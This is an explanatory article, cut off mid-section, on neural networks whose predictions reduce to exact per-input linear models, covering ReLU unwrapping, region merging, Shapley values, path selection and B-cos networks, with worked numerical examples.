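# Neural networks that reduce to a single linear model for each prediction

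## What it means to reduce a prediction to one linear model

A linear model makes a prediction by multiplying each feature of its input by a coefficient and adding the results. It is easy to check the sum and see which features raised or lowered the prediction. This is rarely possible with neural networks, because they pass an input through many layers of arithmetic and the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. But researchers have found or designed some networks whose whole computation, for any one input, equals a linear model. The coefficients change from input to input, but they reproduce the output for each input exactly, so they can be used to explain it. Such networks classify images, score text, predict properties of molecules and make predictions from tables of customer or patient data.

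### An ordinary linear model

Take a model that estimates the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, from its floor area in square metres and its age in years:

price = 20 + 2.5 × area − 1.5 × age

The coefficients are 2.5 and −1.5. For a flat of 80 square metres that is 30 years old, area contributes 2.5 × 80 = 200 and age contributes −1.5 × 30 = −45. Adding the constant term of 20, which belongs to neither feature, gives a price of 175.

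A contribution is a coefficient times a value. The coefficient gives the change in predicted price for one more square metre, while the contribution gives the part of this flat's predicted price that the model assigns to its area. Measuring the area in square feet would make the coefficient about eleven times smaller but leave the contribution at 200. A brand-new flat has an age of zero, so age contributes nothing to its predicted price, even though being new is why the model predicts a higher price for it than for an older flat of the same size.

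*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons for calling linear regression interpretable. The features are measured quantities, each coefficient determines how much its feature raises or lowers the prediction, and these contributions add up without mixing one feature's effect with another's. The paper then lets the coefficients depend on the input, which keeps the form of a linear model but makes it far more powerful.

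### Coefficients that depend on the input

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights and usually adds a learned constant, called a bias, to each result. It then applies a fixed nonlinear rule called an activation function. One common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without activation functions, the layers would combine into a single fixed linear model, no matter how many there were.

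A very small network shows where input-dependent coefficients come from. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, two intermediate units and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = 2h₁ + h₂

For the input (3, 1), both units are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the output is 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂ = 8. The coefficients are 3 and −1, and the contributions are 9 and −1. For the input (1, 3), ReLU sets h₁ to zero, leaving only h₂, so the output is x₁ + x₂ = 4 and both coefficients are 1. Each prediction has its own exact linear model. In this network, the coefficients depend only on which units are on (the activation pattern), but other designs determine them differently.

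Now give h₁ a bias of −1, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1). At (3, 1) the output drops to 6. The coefficients are still 3 and −1 and the contributions still add up to 8, so the linear model needs a constant term of −2. At (1, 3) the unit is off, its bias has no effect, and the constant term is zero. The general form is therefore

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

where x is the list of features, W(x) holds the coefficients for this input and b(x) is the constant term for this input. If the network has several outputs, such as one score per class, W(x) is a matrix with a row for each class and a column for each feature. To explain the score for "goldfinch", one reads the goldfinch row. The linear model covers the scores and goes no further, because turning scores into probabilities takes another nonlinear step (the softmax function). For this reason Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved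 Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, interpret the scores and leave the probabilities alone.

Dynamic linearity is the stricter property that b(x) is zero. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) defines it to mean that the output can be written as W(x)x, where W(x) depends only on the input and the trained parameters. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) uses "dynamic linear" a little more loosely, applying it also to networks with a constant term. It also notes that ReLU networks, usually called "piecewise linear", are strictly "piecewise affine".

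The explanation is complete when the contributions sum exactly to the output, which requires the constant term b(x) to be zero. In the small network with the bias, the contributions 9 and −1 sum to 8, but the output is 6. In a deep network, b(x) can include biases from every layer, and its size can't be determined from the contributions alone.

Much of the literature defines completeness differently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced a widely used method called integrated gradients, requires the attributions to sum to the output minus the output at a chosen baseline input, such as a black image. For a network of the form W(x)x and a baseline of all zeros, the two definitions agree, since the output at zero is zero. They usually differ for other baselines, such as the average customer in a data set.

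### Why a chain of such layers multiplies out to one

Suppose every layer of a network is dynamically linear. With three layers, and with a₁ and a₂ for the results of the first two, the whole argument is

a₁ = W₁(x) x

a₂ = W₂(a₁) a₁ = W₂(a₁) W₁(x) x

f(x) = W₃(a₂) a₂ = W₃(a₂) W₂(a₁) W₁(x) x

The product of the three matrices is W(x). Each matrix after the first depends on an intermediate result, but x and the trained weights determine every intermediate result, so W(x) depends only on x and those weights. The same holds for any number of layers. Groß and colleagues obtain the contributions for a prediction from one forward and one backward pass through the network, without multiplying the matrices one by one.

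Biases add constant terms to the product. If the first two layers have biases b₁ and b₂, then a₂ equals W₂W₁x + W₂b₁ + b₂, so each layer multiplies the constants added by earlier layers. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, write out the full sum for a ReLU network of any depth.

The argument asks little of each layer. *B-cos LM* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, brings in GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, by writing it as the input times a factor:

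GELU(x) = x × (0.5 + 0.5 erf(x/√2))

Here erf is a standard function from statistics, and the bracket is the coefficient. Attention layers also fit this form. They mix information between a transformer's tokens (words or pieces of words) by taking weighted sums of their inputs, using weights they compute from those same inputs.

The GELU example also shows a drawback of coefficients that depend on the input. A feature's coefficient can differ from its gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that feature. At x = 1 the bracket is about 0.84, so GELU multiplies its input by 0.84, but a small increase in x raises the output at a rate of about 1.08 because the bracket grows too. In the model of flat prices, the two numbers were the same. ReLU networks also avoid this problem, since Arya and colleagues point out that their W(x) equals the gradient.

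### The linear model and the computation behind it

Given an input, every network of this kind computes a set of coefficients and then applies them. The explanation contains the coefficients and the resulting contributions, but not the computation that produced the coefficients.

*Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) describes a network that takes a row of a table, such as a patient's record, and outputs the coefficients of a linear model for that patient. The linear model then makes the prediction, so producing the model and applying it are visibly separate steps. Hammer and colleagues explicitly label the coefficient-producing network "non-interpretable". A ReLU network also performs both steps, but it uses the same weights for both, so they can't be assigned to separate components.

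For the small network above, the explanation at (3, 1) consists of the contributions 9 and −1. x₁ has a coefficient of 3 instead of 1 because x₁ is larger than x₂, which switches on h₁, but the explanation doesn't include that comparison. Someone who applied the coefficients 3 and −1 to the input (1, 3) would predict 0, but the network outputs 4.

Opinions differ on how much this omission matters. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) argues that the contributions in ordinary ReLU networks seem a poor guide to what the network has learned because the network arrives at its linear maps in a highly nonlinear way. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say more bluntly that a model with unconstrained input-dependent coefficients is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They have a point, because several different sets of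 coefficients can reproduce the same output exactly, so we learn little from the fact that W(x) exists. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, are more hopeful. Their networks, called PiNets, apply computed coefficients to features that a person has specified. Lobet and Chiaromonte concede that this moves the black box from the features to the coefficients, but they consider it progress because people then have to work out how the network combines features they already understand.

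Most designs therefore constrain the coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise coefficients that change quickly between neighbouring inputs. The B-cos networks in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) promote weight-input alignment, the degree to which a weight vector points in the same direction as the input. They also drop the biases so that the explanation is complete.

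### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

The more common approach is to train a network without designing it to be explained, then apply a separate, post-hoc method to explain it. LIME, a popular post-hoc method, alters the input in many small ways, records the outputs and fits a simple model that approximates the network near that input. Different methods make different approximations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six post-hoc methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. At that level, two methods will often disagree about which features mattered most.

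A built-in explanation comes from the computation that made the prediction. The distinction between built-in and post-hoc explanations is less sharp than the names suggest. Böhle and colleagues extract their explanations by backpropagation, as many post-hoc methods do, but they design the network so that backpropagation returns an exact result.

The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, and its plausibility is how well it agrees with what people regard as the right reason. To illustrate the danger of confusing the two, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation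 when it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, since sensible-looking ones would signal a correct answer, but they would not reflect the model's reasoning. User approval and even user performance are therefore no evidence of faithfulness.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for built-in explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through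 its correlation with age and criminal history, so the linear model could have matched COMPAS's predictions while misdescribing how it computes them. She also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features.

Networks that reduce to a linear model only partly fit Rudin's argument, because the linear model matches the network exactly for just one input, and the network has to supply new coefficients for the next. Jacovi and Goldberg respond to Rudin that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be verified, and they want such models to be tested in the same way as post-hoc methods. Completeness is easier to verify than faithfulness, since it only requires checking that the contributions add up to the output. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can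 only assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary between tasks and models.

The main designs differ in how they set the coefficients, what they count as a feature, and whether they leave a constant term outside the contributions.

| Design | What sets the coefficients | Features | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU networks | Which units are on | Pixels, table columns or other raw inputs | Yes, unless the network has no biases |
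| B-cos networks for images | Alignment between weights and input | Pixels | No |
| B-cos networks for text | Alignment, attention and activation functions | Tokens | No |
| B-cos networks for graphs | Alignment and the graph's connections | Properties of each node | No |
| Mesomorphic networks | A separate network | Table columns | Yes |
| PiNets | A separate network | Features a person specifies, such as pixels | Optional |
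| Trees with linear leaves | The branch that the input follows | Table columns | Usually |
| Rule-based networks | How strongly each rule matches the input | Table columns or the rules themselves | Depends on the design |
| Recurrent networks built to stay linear | The inputs at each step | Tokens or time steps | Depends on the design |

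## How a ReLU network splits into linear models

ReLU networks became widely used because they train well and predict accurately. Although nobody designed them to be easy to explain, they reduce to a linear model for each input, because once we know which units are on, only multiplication and addition remain.

### Multiplying out the layers

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, call the extraction of these linear models "unwrapping". Write a₀ for the input and aₖ for the output of layer k, which has weights Wₖ and biases bₖ. Before ReLU, the layer computes Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ. Now take a matrix Dₖ that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, and put a 1 there for each unit whose result is positive and a 0 for each of the others. Multiplying by Dₖ has the same effect as ReLU, so

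aₖ = Dₖ(Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

For two hidden layers and an output layer, multiplying out the chain gives

W(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

b(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

Each additional layer adds one W and one D to the products and one term to b(x). The D matrices encode the activation pattern and are the only factors that change with x.

A network with two features and two hidden units shows the formulas at work:

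h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

At (2, 1) both units are on, so the network computes 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5, which simplifies to x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.5 and equals 0.5. At (1, 2) the first unit is off. What remains is −(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5, or −x₁ − x₂ + 1.5, which equals −1.5. The coefficient of x₁ is 1 for one input and −1 for the other. The network has four linear models in all:

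| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | on | on | x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.5 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | off | on | −x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 |
| x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | on | off | 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | off | off | 0.5 |

### Linear regions and how many there are

Each row of the table describes a linear region, and two straight lines separate the four regions. In a deeper network, the second layer works on the outputs of the first, so the boundary of a second-layer unit can bend where it crosses a first-layer boundary. The conditions that define each region are still linear inequalities in the original features, so every region is convex with flat sides.

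Sudjianto and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four units. The six units have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of on and off, but only 22 occur in the square of inputs the example covers. The first layer cuts the square into quarters. The second layer cuts the quarter where both first-layer units are on into 11 pieces, and each of the two quarters where only one is on into 5. Where both are off, the second layer receives only zeros, so that quarter is one region with a constant output.

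Depth multiplies regions, because a later layer can cut many earlier regions at once. Take a single feature x between 0 and 1 and the function

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. This folds the interval in half, so any bend the next layer adds appears twice, once in each half. Applying t ten times in a row takes 20 ReLU units and yields 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear pieces, while 20 units in a single layer yield at most 21.

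Villani and McBurney credit Montúfar and colleagues (2014) with bounds on the number of regions in terms of the number of units. Sudjianto and colleagues cite a later result that a network with d input features and L hidden layers of k units each can have on the order of k^(dL) regions, so the number can grow exponentially with depth. For one of the networks they trained, with 35 features and four layers of 40 units, this is about 10²²⁴. That is too many linear models to list, but listing them all is unnecessary because the data can't occupy more regions than the data set has rows.

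The derivation also covers other kinds of network. A convolutional layer, common in image networks, is a linear layer that reuses the same weights across the image. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a few neighbouring numbers, is equivalent to multiplying by another matrix of zeros and ones. Villani and McBurney extend unwrapping to graph convolutional networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks. Each layer of these networks multiplies a table of node features on one side by a matrix A, which describes the graph's connections, and on the other by a weight matrix W. Rearranging the table into one long list turns the two multiplications into a single multiplication by a larger matrix, the Kronecker product of W and A, and the rest of the argument stays the same. They prove a similar result for networks whose data have more than two dimensions, and they treat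 convolutional networks as a special case of graph networks. They also show that a ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree with linear leaves and to a theory in propositional logic, and that the linear form fails for layers that multiply two signals together. Their results are all mathematical proofs, without experiments.

### Extracting and merging regions

Aletheia, a Python toolkit by Sudjianto and colleagues, analyzes only the regions that contain training data. It runs each training example through the network, records its activation pattern, groups the examples that share a pattern, and computes the coefficients and constant term for each group. For every region it lists the number of examples, their average outcome, and how well the region's linear model predicts inside the region and on the training data as a whole. One of its plots draws each linear model's coefficients as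 a line across all the features, which shows whether a feature's coefficient keeps its sign from region to region. A coefficient that is large everywhere but changes sign suggests a nonlinear effect or an interaction with another feature.

A network usually has too many regions to read, so Aletheia can also merge them. It clusters neighbouring regions with similar coefficients and constants, and it moves clusters with too few examples (for example, fewer than 30) into the nearest large cluster. Then it fits a new linear or logistic regression to the examples in each cluster.

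Sudjianto and colleagues tried this on two synthetic data sets (a noisy wave and a pair of concentric circles) and two real ones (Boston house prices and credit data from the scoring company FICO). The table below gives the number of linear models in one trained network per data set, along with scores averaged over 100 repetitions. Two of the scores are squared errors, where lower is better, and the other two are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

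| Data set | Training rows | Linear models in the network | Network's test score | Test score after merging | Linear models after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1,600 | 64 | 0.049 (error) | 0.072 (error) | 10.3 |
| Circles | 1,600 | 530 | 0.917 (AUC) | 0.872 (AUC) | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices | about 405 | 155 | 0.0074 (error) | 0.0079 (error) | 4.0 |
| FICO credit | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 0.800 (AUC) | 0.805 (AUC) | 1.6 |

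The FICO network had almost as many linear models as applicants. Merging them often left just one, and the predictions improved slightly. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that a deep network was more complicated than these data required and that logistic regression would have been enough, as Rudin would expect for structured data with meaningful features. They say the merged models performed close to the original on the other data sets. That is fair for the house prices, but the error on the wave rose by about half and the AUC on the circles fell by 0.045.

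Merging also changes what the coefficients describe. The network's own coefficients follow from its weights, whereas Aletheia fits the merged ones to the outcomes in the data. The original network still sorts inputs into clusters, but a new, simpler model makes the predictions, and the merged coefficients explain only that model's predictions.

A bank may find that tradeoff worthwhile. In a case study on home loans, Sudjianto and colleagues drew a balanced sample from a million loans, about 1% of which had defaulted, and trained a network with two layers of five units on 55 features. The network had 62 regions. Merging cut these to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. In the largest merged region, with 85% of the examples, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value mattered most. In another, where 90% of the borrowers defaulted, the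 most important feature was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. Analysts can check three linear models against what they know about lending, which is the kind of check regulated banks must make before they use a model.

### Why the exact model can be a poor explanation

If the unmerged coefficients were easy to use, there would be little reason to merge them. One difficulty is that they jump. Compare two nearly identical inputs to the worked example, on either side of the line x₁ = x₂:

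| Input | Output | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.51, 1.49) | −1.46 | 1.51 | −4.47 | 1.5 |
| (1.49, 1.51) | −1.50 | −1.49 | −1.51 | 1.5 |

The output barely moves, because a ReLU network is continuous and neighbouring linear models agree along their shared boundary, but their slopes can differ. A reader would conclude from the first row that x₁ raised the output and from the second that it lowered it, though both rows are exact. An image network has thousands of units, and a slight change in lighting can switch many of them on or off at once.

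Most regions also hold very little data. Sudjianto and colleagues found that regions with a single example or, for classification, only one class made up 52.9% of the regions in the house-price network, 84.9% in the circles network and 98.2% in the FICO network. A linear model for 35 features has 36 parameters, but a single example can be used to check only their combined output. Sudjianto and colleagues regard such models as unreliable and restrict local interpretation to regions with enough examples.

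The regions' linear models are all built from the same weights, so a region with few data points need not have arbitrary coefficients. In the FICO network, several of the linear models from the largest regions resembled one another and predicted better across the whole training set than in their own regions. In the circles network, by contrast, the linear models of the five largest regions had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.92 in their own regions but about 0.50 on the full training data, no better than guessing. The slope of a circle changes from point to point, so this is not a defect in the network, but it does mean that each explanation applies only to a tiny neighbourhood.

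The constant term can determine the sign of the output. At (2, 1) in the worked example, the contributions sum to −1, and adding the constant of 1.5 gives an output of 0.5.

Removing every bias from the network eliminates the constant and makes the explanation complete. Hesse and colleagues did this in their X-DNN networks. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every intermediate result by the same number. This switches no unit on or off, so the coefficients stay the same along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero averages the gradient along that line, so for these networks it returns the same contributions as a single pass of unwrapping.

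Removing the biases makes the network less flexible. Doubling the input doubles all its scores, so a bright photograph and a dim copy of it always get the same class. This is often harmless or even welcome for photographs, but it can be a serious restriction for tables, because a network without biases can't represent a threshold on a single positive feature. For example, if age is the only input, the network can't represent a risk that starts to rise at age 60. How much accuracy is lost depends on how much the task relies on such thresholds. Adding a feature that always equals 1 makes them possible again, but it also brings back the constant term that removing the biases eliminated.

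### Exact Shapley values

Many analysts prefer Shapley values to raw contributions, and SHAP, software that estimates them, is among the most popular post-hoc tools. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the weighted average change in the output when the feature is added to a set of other features, taken over all possible sets. A network can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP replaces the missing values, for instance with averages. For an ordinary linear model, the Shapley value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its replacement.

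Villani and McBurney apply this formula to the local linear model and say it gives "cheap and exact SHAP values" for ReLU networks. However, their lemma requires every input formed by replacing some of the original input's values to lie in the same region as the original. They acknowledge in their appendix that this condition will usually fail.

In the worked example, the local model's values differ from the Shapley values. To explain the output at (2, 1), we use 0 as the replacement for both features. The local model gives x₁ a value of 1 × 2 = 2 and x₂ a value of −3 × 1 = −3. The network outputs 0.5 at (2, 1), 3.5 at (2, 0) and 0.5 at both (0, 1) and (0, 0). Including x₁ therefore adds 3 to the output if x₂ is missing and 0 if x₂ is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Likewise, x₂ gets −1.5. The Shapley values sum to 0, which is the difference between the network's outputs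 at (2, 1) and (0, 0), whereas the local model's values sum to −1.

Villani and McBurney also give a formula for the general case, which uses the correct linear model for each altered input. It is exact but takes much more computation, because with 35 features there are 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, sets of features to consider.

When the replacements come from the data instead of a single baseline, even the shape of the answer changes. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, demonstrate this with the function ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both features lie between 0 and 1. They don't discuss Villani and McBurney's claim, but their example bears directly on it. If the two features are independent and every value is equally likely, their formula for the Shapley value of x₁ becomes

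½ [x₁²/2 − (1 − x₂)²/2 + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1/6]

The squares make this a curve, although the network consists of two flat pieces. At (0.2, 0.6) the unit is off, so the local linear model gives both features a coefficient of zero. Their Shapley values are about −0.11 and −0.05, because Shapley values add up to the output, here zero, minus the average output of 1/6.

Filom and colleagues trace the problem to the slanted boundaries between the regions. For decision trees, which cut the input space into boxes, the same kind of Shapley value is constant within each cell of a grid. The lemma is correct but covers only inputs well inside a large region, and the figures above suggest that trained networks have few of those. A lender who has to give a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision can't assume that the local coefficients and the Shapley values will lead to the same reasons.

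### Selecting paths and softening the gates

Two more recent methods start from the same decomposition and give up exactness in the hope of a more readable result.

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) breaks W(x) into paths. A path takes one unit from each layer and is active only if all its units are on. Its coefficients are the product of the weights along it. W(x) is the sum over all active paths, so unwrapping mixes paths that support a class with paths that oppose it. The method works backwards from the output and keeps, in each layer, a limited number of units that raise the chosen class's score relative to the other classes. It can stop before the first layer and use the ordinary local linear model for the layers below.

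A small example from Lim and colleagues shows the trade-off. At the input (1, 4), the network's full linear model is −2x₁ + 5, with an output of 3. One path contributes −x₁ + x₂ and another −x₁ − x₂ + 4, so the effects of x₂ cancel. They call this combination inconsistent and keep only the first path, which gives x₂ a coefficient of 1. But raising x₂ slightly leaves the network's output at exactly 3, as the full model correctly predicts. The selected path shows the evidence that favoured the class and omits the evidence against it.

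Lim and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, an older image network, which they adapted to ten classes of the ImageNet photo collection. The insertion test adds pixels to an image in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and measures how quickly confidence falls. A faster change is better in both tests.

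| Explanation | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients from unwrapping | 0.822 | 0.255 |
| Contributions from unwrapping | 0.883 | 0.215 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.924 | 0.168 |
| Selected paths | 0.936 | 0.179 |

The selected paths did best of seven methods on insertion and came third on deletion. The exact linear model did much worse, with its coefficients and contributions taking the last two places on insertion. Adding or removing many pixels moves the image into other regions, where the linear model for the original image no longer holds, so an exact explanation can still do poorly on these tests.

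The method can also produce several explanations of one prediction by starting from different units in the last hidden layer. For a photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another an ear. For a photograph of a mantis that the network had classified as a prison, the path for "prison" highlighted a background that looked like bars. These examples are single images, and the results vary with the number of units and layers the user allows.

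Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping Into the Black Box*, keeps all the paths and softens the switches. The network makes its prediction as usual. In the backward pass that computes the coefficients, a smooth factor between 0 and 1 takes the place of each 0 or 1 in the D matrices:

factor = sigmoid(z / 0.3)

Here z is the unit's value before ReLU, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at zero. A unit that is barely on and a unit that is barely off both get a factor close to 0.5. Satkiewicz calls the resulting coefficients excitation pullbacks. In the worked example, the coefficient of x₁ changes from 1 to about 0.03 at (1.51, 1.49) and from −1 to about −0.03 at (1.49, 1.51), so the jump between the two points almost disappears. The softened model no longer matches the output exactly, but the error is slight in such a small network. At (1.51, 1.49) it gives −1.48 instead of −1.46.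 In a deep network the factors multiply from layer to layer and shrink the coefficients, and Satkiewicz claims only that the coefficients' direction is meaningful.

Satkiewicz proposes that a network settles early in training on a stable pattern of strongly active paths and then behaves much like a fixed linear model over those paths, which the softened coefficients approximate better than the exact ones do. The experiments used three image networks already trained on ImageNet and one photograph from each of five classes. Satkiewicz compared the ordinary gradients with the pullbacks for each photograph, then altered the photographs step by step in the direction of each. The ordinary gradients look like noise, while the pullbacks show recognisable features of the target class. The pullbacks also look similar across all three networks and for a range of values around 0.3.

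That is evidence of plausibility, but Satkiewicz reports no numerical measure of faithfulness, such as insertion or deletion. The experiments start with trained networks, so they can't show whether a stable pattern forms early in training. The method worked less well on ResNet-50 with a newer set of weights, and Satkiewicz attributes this to a different spread of values before ReLU.

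## The B-cos transformation

Pathwise explanations and excitation pullbacks are methods for finding a more readable version of a trained ReLU network's coefficients. Böhle and colleagues instead changed the network so that training would push the coefficients towards patterns a person can recognise. They introduced their first design, the Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Network (CoDA Net), in April 2021. In 2022 they introduced the B-cos network, which is simpler and fits into standard architectures.

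### CoDA Nets

An ordinary unit multiplies its input by a fixed list of weights. A CoDA unit computes its weights from the input and then applies them to that same input:

w(x) = g(PQx + c)

output = w(x) · x

P and Q are learned matrices, c is a learned list of constants, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The function g rescales a vector to a length of at most 1 without changing its direction. The list c only affects coefficients that multiply the input, so it adds no constant term to the output, even though it looks like a bias.

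Since w(x) has a length of at most 1, the output can't exceed the length of the input, ‖x‖. To get close to that limit, the unit has to produce weights that point in nearly the same direction as the input. The two matrices prevent the unit from copying any input into its weights, which would make a high output easy to reach and uninformative. Q compresses the input, which may have hundreds of entries, into r numbers, and P expands them again. With a small r, the unit can match only a limited set of patterns, which it learns during training.

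Böhle and colleagues demonstrated this on a single unit with r = 3. They trained it to give large outputs for 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits, and the patterns it stored were the digits without the noise. They also proved that a unit without c, trained this way, solves a variant of the classical statistical problem of approximating a data set with only r patterns. In this variant, only the direction of each approximation matters. The proof covers one unit with no classes to tell apart, so it doesn't establish what a deep classifier learns.

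CoDA Nets with 8 million parameters reached between 92.6% and 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This is about the same as ResNets, a standard family of image networks. But each CoDA unit needs many more parameters and more computation than an ordinary unit. In a layer whose units read patches of 3 × 3 positions with 64 channels each, an ordinary unit has 576 weights. With r = 64, the matrix P of one CoDA unit has 576 × 64 = 36,864, and the network must compute 576 new weights for every unit at every position in the image.

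Training therefore took much longer than for conventional networks, and Böhle and colleagues had no result for the full ImageNet. On 100 of its 1,000 classes, their network reached 76.5%, compared with 79.2% for the best of four ResNets trained in the same way. They built it as a plain chain of nine layers, without the skip connections and normalisation layers found in most standard architectures.

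Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Optimising for Interpretability*, reduced the computation required by limiting an upper bound on the length of w(x) instead of the length itself. Each unit can then compute its output from two lists of r numbers, without constructing w(x). They also combined CoDA layers with conventional networks to handle ImageNet, but the output of such a hybrid is explained through the features of an intermediate layer, which conventional layers compute from the pixels.

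### The B-cos unit

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, went back to a fixed weight direction for each unit and let the input change only the scale:

output = ŵ · x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

Here ŵ is the unit's learned weight vector divided by its length, so ŵ has length 1. The cosine is 1 if x and ŵ point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The designer chooses the number B before training. The unit's coefficients for a given input are ŵ times the cosine factor, and there is no constant term.

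The limit on the output follows from the geometry of the dot product, which equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Because ŵ has length 1,

ŵ · x = ‖x‖ cos(x, ŵ)

and the size of the output, ignoring its sign, is

‖x‖ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^B

The cosine is at most 1, so the output is at most ‖x‖. It reaches ‖x‖ only when ŵ points in the same direction as x.

Raising B leaves a perfectly aligned unit unchanged and suppresses the others. The table gives the output as a share of ‖x‖:

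| Angle between weights and input | B = 1 | B = 1.25 | B = 2 | B = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 87% | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| 60° | 50% | 42% | 25% | 18% |
| 80° | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |

Raising B from 1 to 2.5 reduces a unit's output by about a fifth when the angle between its input and weight vector is 30°, and by more than nine tenths when the angle is 80°.

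When B = 1, the cosine factor disappears, leaving an ordinary linear unit with a weight vector of length 1. Any larger B makes the unit nonlinear, so a B-cos network can model nonlinear relationships without ReLU or any other activation function. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that Liu and colleagues had already tested an equivalent unit with B = 2 in 2018 to improve accuracy. The contribution of Böhle and colleagues was to use the unit for explanation and to scale it up.

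A B-cos unit needs no more weights than an ordinary one, so B-cos layers can replace the linear and convolutional layers of an existing architecture one for one. The extra arithmetic made training and prediction up to 60% slower than in conventional networks of the same size, though Böhle and colleagues expected better code to reduce the slowdown.

### A two-layer example

Take the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and set B = 2. The first layer has two units:

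| Weights ŵ | ŵ · x | Cosine | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

The first unit's weights, (0.6, 0.8), point in the same direction as the input, so its output reaches the limit of 5. The other unit's weights are 53° away from the input, and its output is little more than a third of that limit.

The second layer has one unit, with weights (0, 1). Its input is (1.8, 5), which has length 5.31. The dot product is 5, the cosine is 5 / 5.31 ≈ 0.941, and the output is about 4.70.

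To collapse the two layers into one linear model, write each unit as its coefficients for this input. In the first layer these are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0) and 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). The second layer multiplies the first of these by 0 and the second by 0.941. The result is

W(x) ≈ (0.56, 0.75)

The contributions are 1.69 for the 3 and 3.01 for the 4, and they add up to the output of 4.70.

The second layer gives the unit with weights (1, 0) a weight of zero, but that unit still affects the result. Its output of 1.8 turns the second layer's input slightly away from (0, 1), which lowers the cosine. If the unit had output 0, the final score would have been 5. The coefficients 0.56 and 0.75 include this reduction, but a reader can't tell from them which unit caused it.

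### Why training aligns the weights

The formula allows badly aligned weights, as the unit with weights (1, 0) shows. Alignment comes from training.

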